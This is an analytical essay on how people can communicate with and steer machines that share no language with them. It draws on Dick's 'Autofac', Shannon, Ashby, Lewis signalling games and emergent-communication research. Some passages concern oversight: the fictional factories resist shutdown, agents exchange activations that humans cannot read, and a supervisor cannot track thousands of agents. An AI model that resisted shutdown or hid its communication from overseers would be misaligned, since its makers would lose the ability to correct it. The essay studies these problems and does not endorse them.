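# Communicating with and steering a machine that shares no language with its makers

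## What it means for a machine to share no language with its makers

A person who wants a machine to behave differently can usually work its controls, rewrite its program or, with many recent systems, tell it in plain words. A machine that shares no language with its makers is harder to communicate with because it acts on its own and nobody can tell it anything in words. Work on the problem draws on linguistics and the theory of communication, which study how two parties come to understand each other, and on interpretability research, which tries to find out what the internal states of AI systems represent and do. "Autofac", a novelette that the American writer Philip K. Dick published in *Galaxy Science Fiction* in November 1955, is an early fictional portrayal of the problem.

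### The factories in "Autofac"

In the short story reproduced on Fandom's *Autofac (short story)* page, a planet-wide network of automatic factories takes over feeding and supplying the population during a world war. Five years after the war begins, it has ended, but the network is still running and using up the minerals that survivors need to rebuild. Only an Institute of Applied Cybernetics knew how to control the network, and the war wiped out that knowledge before the Institute could pass it on. A survivor named O'Neill sees the problem as one of communication, because people have to rediscover the signals that mean something to the factories, perhaps half a dozen out of a billion.

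O'Neill and two companions wait for a driverless delivery truck and try to provoke a reaction. They smash the goods it has unloaded, and the truck contacts the factory and puts down an identical load. They put that load back on the truck, which tips it off again. Then they taste the milk, spit it out and curse, and the truck ejects a form that lists possible defects with a box beside each. O'Neill expects that the factory would test the milk for any defect on the list, find nothing and ignore the complaint. So he has a companion write in the blank space at the bottom that the product is "thoroughly pizzled". Because the word is nonsense, the factory has no test for it and sends a representative to collect the missing data.

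The representative speaks English, in the recorded voice of a dead technician, and announces that it is "not capable of conceptual thought". It reports that the milk meets every standard and asks what "pizzled" means. O'Neill uses the question to tell it that a product is pizzled when it is made without being needed. The representative replies that the area needs milk, that the network is the only source and that its original instructions describe milk as essential to the human diet. The survivors offer to go without milk, then to make their own. O'Neill then tells it that the war is over and that nobody needs the network any more. The representative answers that shutdown begins only when the network's production merely duplicates production outside it, and at present there is none outside. The survivors cannot easily start any, because the network holds the equipment. One of the men clubs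 the representative to pieces. A repair team carries off the wreck, and an exact duplicate comes in through the door.

After that O'Neill stops arguing. He works out that the Detroit and Pittsburgh factories are both short of tungsten, so he has the settlements collect all they can find and leaves it in a heap equally far from both. The factories fight over it, the fight grows into a war across the network, and deliveries stop. Thirteen months later the settlements have sunk into something close to barbarism and the local factory is a ruin. In a sealed level beneath it, machinery is still shooting capsules into the sky. Each capsule holds microscopic machines that begin to build a miniature factory where they land.

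In a 1976 remark reproduced on the website Philip K. Dick Fans, Dick explained that he had been wondering whether fully automated factories might begin to show the survival instinct of living things, not thinking about communication. The roboticist Robin Murphy (2018), in *Autofac (short story, streaming episode)*, objected that the premise contradicts itself, since factories too stupid to notice that they are overproducing could hardly be clever enough to adapt to every attack. Murphy may be right that factories that stupid could not adapt so well, but seems to misread the text in describing them that way. The factories constantly sample what the population has, but would stop only in response to other producers' output. Real machines also often perform a task very well while lacking information that any bystander has, as a fusion controller described later shows.

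### Four things that may be missing

A channel is a physical path by which a signal from one party changes the state of the other. The survivors have a channel from the start, though a poor one, because the truck's sensors register the smashed crates and the truck responds to them.

The men fail at that stage because they and the truck share no code, meaning a rule that pairs signals with meanings. They smash the crates to signal that the deliveries should stop, but the truck's program treats smashed crates as goods to replace. The defect form supplies a tiny code of sorts, which lets a person express little except complaints about quality. The representative speaks English, a far larger code, but O'Neill still makes no progress.

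Shared concepts are distinctions that both parties draw in the same way, so a signal can mean the same thing to both. A missing word is a smaller problem than a missing concept. The network doesn't have the word "pizzled", but O'Neill defines it in one sentence. However, his definition depends on the idea of a product that people no longer want, and for the network a need is whatever the original instructions list and nobody else supplies. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a compact way to write down such gaps.

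*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses C<sub>M</sub> for the set of concepts that a machine understands and C<sub>H</sub> for the set that a human interpreter understands. If C<sub>M</sub> lies inside C<sub>H</sub>, the person can follow every concept that the machine uses. Only the machine understands the concepts in C<sub>M</sub> that are outside C<sub>H</sub>, although a person may be able to learn some of them with effort or a good explanation. O'Neill has the opposite problem, a concept in C<sub>H</sub> that is missing from C<sub>M</sub>. The concepts that only the machine has are a problem for anyone trying to read it, while anyone trying to persuade it has to deal first with the concepts that only people have.

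The last of the four is a readiness to respond, meaning that a signal the machine has understood affects what it does because it bears on what the machine is pursuing. The network has this readiness for one kind of fact. Its own rule would start the shutdown if there were evidence of sufficient outside production, but evidence of what people wish for has no effect.

It is hard to tell from the dialogue whether O'Neill fails because the representative lacks the concept of an unwanted product, or because it understands the concept but its shutdown rule doesn't use it. A better explanation might help in the first case, but in the second no explanation would, and someone would have to change the rule. The machine keeps running in both cases, so an outside observer sees no difference.

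From here on, persuading means changing what an agent does by giving it reasons that it understands and weighs, which requires all four of these things. Steering is broader and covers any way of changing what a system does, including ways that give it no reasons. The heap of tungsten is a very crude form of steering. It changed the factories' behaviour enormously, but it also wrecked the industry O'Neill had hoped to take over.

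The biologist Michael Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, arranged systems along what he called an axis of persuadability, according to the kind of intervention that works on them. At one end is a mechanical clock, which a person can change only by rebuilding it. Next come simple self-regulating circuits such as thermostats. These hold a setpoint, a stored value that the circuit works to maintain, and a person who can rewrite the setpoint need not know how the circuit will reach it. Animals respond to rewards, punishments and training, and here the trainer does not even need to know how the animal stores its goals. Human beings stand at the far end, because an argument can change their plans and commitments. (Levin's word covers the whole axis; "persuading" in the sense above belongs only to the far end.)

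Levin insists that nobody can infer a system's place on this axis from its origin or materials. One has to try different interventions and see which gives the most prediction and control for the least effort. People who guess wrong may attribute hopes to a thermostat, or micromanage a system that would have responded to a simple request. By that test, O'Neill guessed wrong at first, because he tried to argue with the network about shutting down when, on that matter, it behaves much like a circuit with a setpoint.

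### Networks, policies and language models

Most of the relevant machines are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights, arranged in layers. Training gradually changes the weights to reduce a numerical measure of the network's errors. Engineers don't choose individual weights to mean anything, so they have no commented program to consult when the network puzzles them.

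An activation is the list of numbers that the network holds at one layer while it processes an input. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, explains in its glossary that the weights stay fixed once the network is in use, while the activations are different for every input. Roughly, the weights hold what the network has learned, and the activations are what it is currently computing.

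A policy is the rule, often a trained network, by which an agent chooses its next action from what it observes. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by scoring the agent's actions with a number, the reward, and adjusting the policy to increase that number. This procedure needs no words. A language model, by contrast, is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and use tools.

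### Where the lack exists in 2026

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are language models that learned from vast amounts of human writing, and people instruct them in ordinary sentences. Such a system, taken as a whole, plainly shares a channel and a code with people, and it appears to share many of their concepts. It may not respond as it should, but people don't have to write "pizzled" on a form to get its attention. The lack of a shared language that Dick described still exists in narrower cases.

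Some machines that share no language with their makers are controllers and game players that learned by trial and error. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how researchers working with the Swiss Plasma Center used reinforcement learning to train a network to run the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a fusion reactor that uses them to hold a very hot gas, called a plasma, in place. In one experiment, the network used coils that were not meant to keep the plasma stable, and it had no information about their actual purpose. The team could have explained this to a human operator in one sentence. Instead, they removed those coils from the network's available actions and retrained it, after which it controlled the plasma without straining the machine. This steering worked, but it depended on the team being able to retrain the network. Once a controller's weights are fixed, the reward no longer affects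 it, and its makers can communicate with it only through whatever it measures.

Engineers are actively developing controllers like this. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites work from the same year on three fusion machines, DIII-D, EAST and EXL-50U. The question of concepts is clearer with game-playing programs. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became a superhuman chess player by playing against itself. Human grandmasters discuss each other's games with words such as "fork" and "pin", which players developed together over many games and conversations. AlphaZero did not learn from those games or conversations, and *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people will probably need new words to understand its play.

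People also lack a shared language with the internal workings of language models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's language model, takes in words, processes them as long lists of numbers called activations, and produces words again. Researchers with access to the model can copy every number and overwrite any of them, but they have no dictionary for the numbers and cannot easily read them. Anthropic has trained a pair of models in an attempt to put activations into text. This matters even for a model that writes perfect English, because its writing may not report everything it computes.

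Machines can also use codes among themselves, though for now mostly in research. According to *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026), deployed systems in which several language-model agents work together still exchange ordinary text. But *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) presents a method for one agent to send another its activations instead of a written message. A person who intercepted them would have a list of numbers and no key for decoding them. Another model might not understand them much better. Copies of one model can share such internal states directly, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains, but different models generally need some translation first.

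In the remaining case, the makers share a language with the machine but have no channel to it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) discusses open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that other people can reuse and modify them. A developer who later finds a fault can publish a corrected version but cannot reach the copies already running on other people's computers. Whoever runs such a copy can still talk to it in English, so whether a channel exists depends on who is trying to reach the machine. The table takes the point of view of the makers or, for codes between machines, of a person listening in.

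| Case | Channel | Code | Shared concepts | Readiness to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The factories in "Autofac" | Present but poor | Partial: English, without the control signals | Doubtful for "no longer wanted" | Only to outside production |
| Controllers and game players that learned without words | Present: observations and, during training, reward | Missing for reasons and explanations | Missing or uncertain | To reward during training; not to reasons |
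| Activations inside a language model | Present: researchers can read and overwrite them | Missing | Uncertain | The whole model responds to words; overwriting an activation gives it no reasons |
| Codes between machines | Present if a person can tap the exchange | Missing | Uncertain | Depends on the receiving machine |
| Deployed machines out of their makers' reach | Missing | Often present | Often present | Makers cannot draw on it |

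## Why persuasion needs a channel, and how much it must carry

O'Neill had good reasons for wanting the factories to stop, and none of them worked. For a reason to persuade an agent, five things have to be true:

1. The reason reaches the agent.
2. The agent decodes it as the sender meant it.
3. The agent has the concepts that the reason uses.
4. The agent believes it.
5. The reason bears on something that the agent is pursuing.

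The list again covers channel, code, shared concepts and readiness to respond, but it divides readiness into belief and aims. These are separate because an agent may care a great deal about a fact and still think the person reporting it is lying.

Persuasion fails if any one of these five conditions fails, however well the other four are met. This follows almost directly from what persuading means, since nobody can weigh a reason they never received. The probabilities also multiply, so if each condition has an 80% chance of holding once the ones before it hold, all five hold only about a third of the time. Steering requires less than persuasion, but even cutting a machine's power needs some physical path to it.

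### What gets through

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon worked out how to measure how much of a message reaches the receiver. He treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages and left its meaning aside, because a communication system has to work whichever message the sender picks. Weaver (1949), explaining the theory to general readers, warned against confusing information in this sense with meaning. Separating the two is useful when a machine shares no language with its makers, because people can check whether anything gets through before they know how the machine interprets it.

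The unit is the bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely messages. A choice among N equally likely messages takes log<sub>2</sub> N bits. Now let X stand for what people send and Y for what the machine does. The entropy H(X) = −Σ p(x) log<sub>2</sub> p(x) measures how uncertain an observer is about X before seeing anything, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer has seen Y. The difference between them is the mutual information:

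I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Without a channel, X has no effect on Y. Watching the machine reveals nothing about what people sent, so H(X|Y) equals H(X) and the mutual information is zero. Shannon considered a line so noisy that its output is independent of its input. With two equally likely symbols, about half still come out right by chance, and the receiver would do as well by flipping a coin. Likewise, someone who shouts "stop" and "go" at a machine that cannot hear could find that it does what they said half the time.

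The zero depends on people choosing their signals independently of everything else the machine senses. If they shout "stop" only when it rains, and the machine shuts down in the rain, the shouting and the shutdowns will be correlated even though the shouting has no effect. To test whether a signal has an effect, people can choose it by coin toss and check whether the machine's behaviour correlates with the result.

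Mutual information above zero shows only that a channel exists. In "Autofac", the men communicated something to the truck by smashing the crates, but not what they meant. Shannon distinguished noise, which changes a signal unpredictably, from distortion, which always changes the same signal in the same way. A receiver can undo distortion as long as no two signals come out alike. The men's trouble was closer to distortion, and they could have overcome it by learning how the truck responds.

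### The arithmetic of stopping and redirecting

An off switch has two settings, so setting it once conveys at most 1 bit. Picking one of 1,000 equally likely courses of action takes log<sub>2</sub> 1,000, or about 10 bits, so a two-way switch would have to be set ten times.

Noise increases the number of signals needed to convey the same information. If it flips a one-bit signal 10% of the time, the uncertainty left after the signal arrives is −(0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1 + 0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9), or about 0.47 bits, so the signal carries about 0.53 bits. The loss is more than 10% because the receiver does not know which signals were flipped. For the same reason, in Shannon's example, a line that sends 1,000 bits a second and gets 1% of them wrong has a true rate of 919 bits a second rather than 990.

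The table compares the two jobs over a switch that noise flips 10% of the time. Repetition here means sending every signal five times and having the machine go by the majority.

| | Stop or carry on | Choose one of 1,000 courses |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed | 1 bit | About 10 bits |
| Chance of success without repetition | 90% | 35% |
| Chance of success with repetition | 99% | 92% |
| Signals used with repetition | 5 | 50 |

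Some codes are more efficient than repetition. Shannon proved that a sender can make errors as rare as desired at any rate below the channel's capacity. For this switch, capacity corresponds to about 19 signals for each choice among 1,000 options. That figure holds only over a long run of choices, and codes that come close to it cause long delays.

An argument needs far more bits than either job does. One premise of O'Neill's case, "the war is over", takes 75 bits on a teletype with 32 symbols, which uses 5 bits a character. A code that exploited the predictability of English would need fewer, but it would still have to carry the other premises.

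Stopping a machine therefore takes much less information than redirecting it, and redirecting it takes less than arguing with it. But one bit is enough to stop a machine only if somebody has already built in a stopping routine and people know which signal triggers it. If O'Neill's guess of six working signals in a billion is right, someone trying signals at random, without repeating any, would need about 140 million attempts on average to find one. Simply halting a machine can also do damage, as with an aircraft in flight, and a safe shutdown is then one of many possible courses of action.

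### Requisite variety

Ross Ashby was an English psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. His book *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) gives a more general limit on control, using a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, D, picks a row. The other, R, sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. R tries to allow as few different outcomes as possible. If no outcome appears twice in any column, R can get the same outcome in at most one row per column. So with r rows and c columns, R must allow at least r/c different outcomes across all the rows. In Ashby's example, which has nine rows and three columns, R cannot get below three outcomes.

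By the law of requisite variety, the variety of the outcomes, measured as a logarithm, is at least the variety of D's moves minus the variety of R's. When a person supervises a machine, D's moves (the rows) are the situations the machine gets into, and R's moves (the columns) are the signals the person can send. If 1,000 situations each need a different correction and the person can send only a one-bit signal, at least 500 different outcomes remain.

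The off switch avoids this because its column breaks the rule against repetition. "Off" gives the same outcome in every row, so the person doesn't need to know which row the machine is in or match the signal to it. Anyone trying to correct the machine without stopping it has to know the row and choose the signal that fits it.

Ashby concluded that a regulator can regulate no better than its capacity as a channel of communication allows, and his exercises illustrate the quantities involved. A ship's bridge can order one of nine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second. This comes to about 6.3 bits a second, which is normally enough to keep a ship safe. In another exercise, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His signallers can bring him a total of 576,000 bits a day, and he can dictate 360,000 bits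 of orders. Both figures fall far short of the enemy's ten million, even though the general and his staff speak the same language.

A person supervising many language-model agents could be in the general's position. Capacity rarely limits what a person can tell one model, since they can send it thousands of words, but nobody can read everything that thousands of agents do. The makers of an open-weight model have no channel to the copies that other people run.

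How much people need to send also depends on what the machine can do alone. Ashby pointed out that if a regulator works perfectly, anyone who can set its target controls the outcome completely, as with a thermostat's setpoint. If the machine can follow a chosen course unaided, people need to send the ten bits for choosing among 1,000 courses only once; otherwise, they must also keep sending corrections.

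Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the law a limited tautology and warned that treating it as an empirical truth could make designers miss options. Ashby would have accepted the first point, since he wrote that the law owes nothing to experiment. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a complex environment only by increasing or decreasing its random movement. The example shows that not every difference in the environment needs its own response. A machine that searches for a good course by itself might likewise need only an occasional "better" or "worse".

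### LaCroix's argument for language

If people have to get information into a machine, it is tempting to conclude that they have to share a language with it. The philosopher Travis LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, defends roughly that conclusion. His main claim is that linguistic communication is a necessary condition for robust value alignment, where value alignment means getting an AI system's objectives to match people's. He also offers a weaker version, that linguistic communication is highly valuable for alignment. His main argument has three premises:

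- The alignment problem is a type of principal-agent problem, the economists' name for what can go wrong when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent).
- Principal-agent problems are fundamentally about the transfer of information, and not about misaligned values as such.
- Language is uniquely robust and flexible, and can transfer information to any degree of specificity.

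The comparison with delegation fits most uses of AI well enough, but less well where the agent has no use for anything people could offer it. Economists' agents respond to pay and penalties, and the standard solutions assume a court that can verify what happened, but O'Neill can't pay the factories or sue them.

LaCroix supports the premise about information in two ways, one of which is a toy case. The principal picks a number, and both receive a payoff only if the agent guesses it. Their values match perfectly, but the agent still usually fails because it lacks information. The case is sound, and it isolates the need for a channel. With numbers from 1 to 1,000, the agent succeeds on average once in a thousand tries without a channel and every time with a reliable ten-bit one.

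On the other side, a result from economics shows that if principal and agent have no private information, the principal can write a contract that makes the agent do what the principal would have done, even when their aims conflict. LaCroix infers that misaligned values alone are not enough to cause the alignment problem. The inference holds inside the model, which he admits is an idealisation, but it assumes that the principal has leverage. If O'Neill and the network knew everything about each other, the network would still carry on, because its shutdown rule gives his wishes no weight. LaCroix's own definition of the alignment problem also lists a misaligned objective and unequal information as separate ways for it to arise, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that information is what fundamentally matters. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment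 Problem* (2026) has a more defensible version, in which such problems come from incentives and unequal information interacting.

In arguing for language, LaCroix points to compositionality, meaning that speakers can combine parts into phrases and work out the meaning of the whole from the parts and their arrangement. This lets people specify a goal as finely as they like. But the guessing game doesn't need language. Ten on-or-off signals from a lamp would be enough, provided that both sides know the code. Language works better when the sender wants to express something that nobody listed beforehand. Programming languages and mathematical notation can also do this within their own fields, although LaCroix uses "linguistic" to mean roughly natural language. His argument seems to establish that open-ended delegation needs a compositional code and enough capacity, which is weaker than his main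 claim.

His second argument is that objectives fixed in advance are too rigid for a changing world. Watching people leaves their values ambiguous, because many different objectives would explain the same behaviour. Asking them is faster, and in high-stakes cases there may be no time to watch. All of this supports the weaker version of his claim. *How to Talk so Robots will Learn* (2022) also supports it, finding that descriptions of the reward generalised better than instructions about what to do now. Neither argument rules out a slower method that achieves the same result without language.

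LaCroix was pessimistic about language models and considered their output literally meaningless, but he also wrote that the understanding of language needed for alignment only has to be functional. People now direct these models in ordinary sentences and the models act on them, which looks much like functional understanding. That doesn't make the models aligned, and LaCroix regards language as necessary for alignment but obviously not sufficient.

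### Animals, infants and meeting in New York

People often influence animals and infants without using language. A dog learns to sit for food, and a baby stops crying when someone picks it up. In most such cases nobody has given the dog or the baby a reason, so the influence is steering. It still uses a channel, because the dog has to see the hand or smell the food. LaCroix similarly writes that simple channels can align simple values.

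The boundary is blurred, though. A parent who points at a hot stove and winces has given a toddler something close to a reason. LaCroix himself cites the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on how people with enough common ground can commit to a joint task without complex language. Both count against any strict rule that persuasion requires words, but the parent still needs some way to get the warning to the child.

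A harder case for the channel condition comes from the economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Schelling asked people to coordinate with partners they could not contact. His sample was small and, in his word, "unscientific", but the answers clustered strikingly.

| Task | What people answered |
|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | 36 heads, 6 tails |
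| Circle one of 7, 100, 13, 26, 99, 555 | 37 of 41 chose one of the first three, with 7 just ahead of 100 |
| Tick one of 16 squares in a grid | 24 of 41 chose the top left |
| Meet someone in New York City, place unknown | A majority chose Grand Central Station |
| Choose the time of that meeting | Nearly everyone chose noon |
| Write any positive number | Two-fifths wrote 1 |
| Name a sum of money | 12 of 41 named $1,000,000 |
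| Split $100 into two piles | 36 of 41 split it evenly |
| Vote with the majority after a first ballot that Robinson led, 29 to 28 | 20 of 22 chose Robinson |
| Find a fellow parachutist, using a map | 7 of 8 met at the bridge |

Two people picked at random from this sample would match on heads or tails about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the grid they would match at least a third of the time, compared with one in sixteen by chance. According to *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, later researchers have widely replicated these results. Schelling called such answers focal points, because each person expects the other to expect them.

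So two parties can end up doing the same thing without exchanging a message, by drawing on a shared sense of what stands out. Schelling wrote that prominence depends on time, place and who the people are, and he thought his respondents might have chosen Grand Central because they were in New Haven, Connecticut. The agreement comes from a common background, much as rain could explain both the shouting and the shutdown. If one partner privately decided that today she would rather meet at the Empire State Building, the other would still go to Grand Central, because he has no way to learn that she changed her mind. People need to get such a change of mind across to a machine that is already doing something else.

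Schelling also noticed that a missing channel can help one side. In one version of the map problem, A knew where B was, but B did not know where A was. Most of the Bs sat still, and nearly all the As walked the whole way to them. A party that can send but not receive does even better, because it can announce where it will wait and no counteroffer can reach it. A machine that reports its plans but cannot take in a reply would have the same advantage over the people around it, without intending to.

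Focal points might still help with machines that have picked up human ideas of what is prominent. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave language models two sets of 14 coordination questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to coordinate, the models kept up with the people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then picked whichever option came first in a shuffled list. The main comparison used open-weight models much weaker than the best of 2026, so the size of the gap may have changed.

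Those models had at least learned from human writing. A controller trained only on plasma measurements has no evident source for the idea that noon is a natural time to meet. A prompt asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans did close the gap for the language models, but it was written in English and so relied on a shared language.

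## How two parties come to share a code

A prompt in English helps only a machine that already reads English. If words get their meanings by agreement, the first human speakers must have faced a similar difficulty, because they had no words in which to agree. The philosopher Bertrand Russell remarked that we can hardly imagine "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" deciding to call a cow a cow, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts.

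David Lewis, another philosopher, answered in *Convention* (1969) that people can have a convention without ever agreeing on one. He started from coordination problems like the ones Schelling had posed. Lewis defined a convention as a regularity in how people act when such a problem recurs. Everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and wants to conform as long as the others do, though a different regularity would also have worked. Drivers in the United States keep to the right because the other drivers do, although the left would serve equally well.

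Lewis also required all of this to be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Tyler Burge objected that this requirement is too strong. The members of an isolated society might believe that their language is the only possible one, and their words would still be conventional. If Burge is right, a machine could take part in a convention without knowing that the practice is conventional.

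### The smallest signalling game

Lewis applied the idea to meaning with a simple game. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal that has no prior meaning. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both players win if the receiver chooses it.

Suppose a machine should either stop or carry on, and the two are equally likely. A person knows which is right and can show the machine a blue lamp or a yellow one. The person and the machine each have four possible strategies, which makes 16 pairs. The table gives the success rate of each pair.

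| | Machine stops on blue, carries on at yellow | Machine carries on at blue, stops on yellow | Machine always stops | Machine always carries on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person shows blue for "stop", yellow for "carry on" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Person shows yellow for "stop", blue for "carry on" | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Person always shows blue | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Person always shows yellow | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

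Two pairs always succeed, two always fail and 12 succeed half the time. Lewis called the two perfect pairs signalling systems, and nothing in the game favours one over the other. A machine that cannot see the lamp is right half the time by guessing, while one that sees it clearly but assumes the opposite convention is always wrong. The second machine still receives a full bit from every signal by Shannon's measure. Its errors come only from distortion, and it could correct them by swapping the two meanings if it had some way to learn that they were reversed.

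With ten states, ten signals and ten acts, there are 10! = 3,628,800 perfect codes, because the sender can give the first state any of ten signals, the next state any of the remaining nine, and so on. A receiver who picks one of these codes at random will on average get one state in ten right. Specifying the right code takes only about 22 bits, but the sender cannot send those bits as a message, because the receiver has no code for reading them. The players have to get the information from their successes and failures.

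### Learning by trial and error

Lewis's players are rational and already have thoughts about each other. *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* suggests that this is partly why the model had little influence on philosophers who wanted to explain meaning in naturalistic terms. In 1996 the philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that natural selection could produce the same signalling systems without rational players. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* that simple learning can also produce them, in players who only repeat what has worked.

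In one scheme, the sender has an urn for each state and the receiver has an urn for each signal. Every urn starts with one ball for each available choice. A player chooses by drawing a ball at random from the relevant urn and putting it back. After a success, both players add another ball of the kind they drew, and after a failure they change nothing.

Suppose the machine ought to stop, the person draws blue, and the machine draws "stop". After this success, the person's urn for "stop" holds two blue balls and one yellow, and the machine's urn for blue holds two "stop" balls and one "carry on". The next time the machine ought to stop, the chance of success is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or about 61%. When it ought to carry on, the chance has dropped to about 42%, because a blue lamp now tends to stop it. Blue then succeeds only a third of the time and yellow half the time, so yellow balls tend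 to build up in the person's urn for "carry on", and the first success has pushed both players towards using blue for "stop" and yellow for "carry on".

Argiento and colleagues proved that the success rate tends to 100% with probability 1, and that each of the two codes emerges half the time. Nobody proposes a code, and Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès pointed out in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011) that the players may not even know they are communicating. A machine with no concept of language could therefore come to share a code with its makers, provided that both sides want the same outcome (a later section drops this assumption) and that success changes what they do next.

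Many existing machines fail the last condition because their controllers stop learning once their weights are fixed. One side can still learn, though. Argiento and colleagues describe a protocol in which the sender picks a code and never deviates, and the receiver eventually conforms to it. A machine with fixed weights also keeps to its code, so people have to do all the conforming, as O'Neill was trying to do when he searched for the factories' half-dozen working signals.

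### Codes that fall short

In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms finds that signalling can fail to evolve in populations where successful strategies spread, if one state is much more common than the other. He had called the emergence of meaning in these games "a moral certainty" in 1996, but later wrote, "I was wrong." If state 1 occurs 90% of the time, a receiver who ignores every signal and always does act 1 is right 90% of the time. Receivers who start to attend to the signals are right only half the time, because most senders still send them regardless of the state. With a little random mutation, signalling still evolves if the more common state occurs less than about 78% of the time. Above that, populations sometimes evolve to signal and sometimes end up permanently ignoring signals.

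An order to stop is likely to be a rare signal of this kind. If a machine should stop one time in a hundred, it can be right 99% of the time by ignoring the signal and never stopping. Skyrms notes that the problem goes away if the rare case matters enough, as it does for animals that warn each other of predators. For a machine in training, this would presumably mean a large penalty for missing the signal.

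With three equally likely states, a population can get stuck with a code that only partly works. Senders use one signal for both state 1 and state 2, and use the other two signals interchangeably for state 3, so receivers succeed two-thirds of the time. In simulations by Kevin Zollman, 4.7% of runs ended like this and the rest reached a perfect code. Mutation seems to fix this problem too. Hu and colleagues proved that players who learn with urns can also end up with flawed codes, in which some states have several signals and some signals stand for several states. One of their examples is 80% as efficient as a perfect code. People who reached such a code with a machine might take a long time to notice its flaws, since most of their signals would work.

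Open-ended delegation also needs a compositional code rather than a list of ten signals for ten states, and these simple learners have trouble with messages made of parts. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) gives the example of a receiver who has to work out what a professor is wearing. One sender signals "dress" or "suit" and another signals "red" or "blue". A person who missed the colour would still know whether it was a dress or a suit. The standard receiver learns each combination as a single unit, so if it misses half of the message, it loses the information in the other half too. Freeborn solves this by changing the receiver so that it learns from each part separately, or from all the information available. In experiments he cites, people quickly settled on signals with parts they could recombine, so they apparently need no such help.

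### Codes that machines invent

Around 2016, several teams began training pairs of neural networks to play games much like Lewis's, in a field now called emergent communication. The typical set-up is still much the same. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes agents with little or no prior language that share a task each can complete only with information the others hold. Reinforcement learning shapes their messages, and no one supervises the content. Some early teams reported that their networks had invented languages that people could interpret.

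In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Kottur, Moura and colleagues examined what those reports depended on. Their game has 64 objects, one for each combination of four shapes, four colours and four styles. One network, A-BOT, sees an object. Another, Q-BOT, doesn't see it but has to report two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, and only Q-BOT knows which two. Q-BOT asks a one-symbol question and A-BOT gives a one-symbol answer. They do this twice, and then Q-BOT guesses. Each network receives a reward of 1 if both attributes are right and −10 otherwise. The researchers trained the networks on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest, under three sets of restrictions.

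| Symbols available to Q-BOT and A-BOT | Does A-BOT remember the first round? | Training objects: both attributes right | New objects: both attributes right | New objects: at least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 and 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 and 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 and 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% | 94.9% |

When the networks had 64 symbols each, A-BOT mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers together as a code for the whole object. New objects had no code, so the networks did badly on them.

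Q-BOT encoded its whole task in its first question, and A-BOT spread its answer over both rounds, so that its second symbol meant nothing without its first. A person would instead expect A-BOT to use one symbol for blue, another for square and so on, because the allowance of 3 and 12 symbols provides exactly one symbol for each attribute and one for each value.

The networks developed stable meanings for their symbols only after the researchers cut A-BOT's vocabulary to four symbols and wiped its memory between rounds. One of Q-BOT's symbols was then always a request for the colour, and in reply to that request, A-BOT's symbol 1 always meant blue.

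The test used only about 13 objects, a fifth of the 64, and the networks were tiny by present standards, but the main lesson does not depend on the exact percentages. The researchers got a human-readable code by making the channel worse. The reward did not favor that code, because all three codes earned full marks in training.

### Translating a message by the belief it produces

People may still be able to translate a code they cannot read. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) worked with networks that sent each other lists of 64 numbers, and called this code neuralese. Nobody speaks both neuralese and English, and there are no translated texts to learn from. The researchers therefore treated two messages as having the same meaning if both lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

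For a message z, let β(z) be the probabilities that a listener should assign to the situations that the speaker might be in. Bayes' rule gives these from how often the speaker sends z in each situation. The mismatch between a machine's message z and a human phrase z′ is then

D = average of Σ β(z) log [β(z)/β(z′)]

where the sum runs over the speaker's possible situations and the average over the contexts in which the messages occur. It is zero when the two messages always produce identical beliefs. The best translation of z is the phrase with the smallest mismatch.

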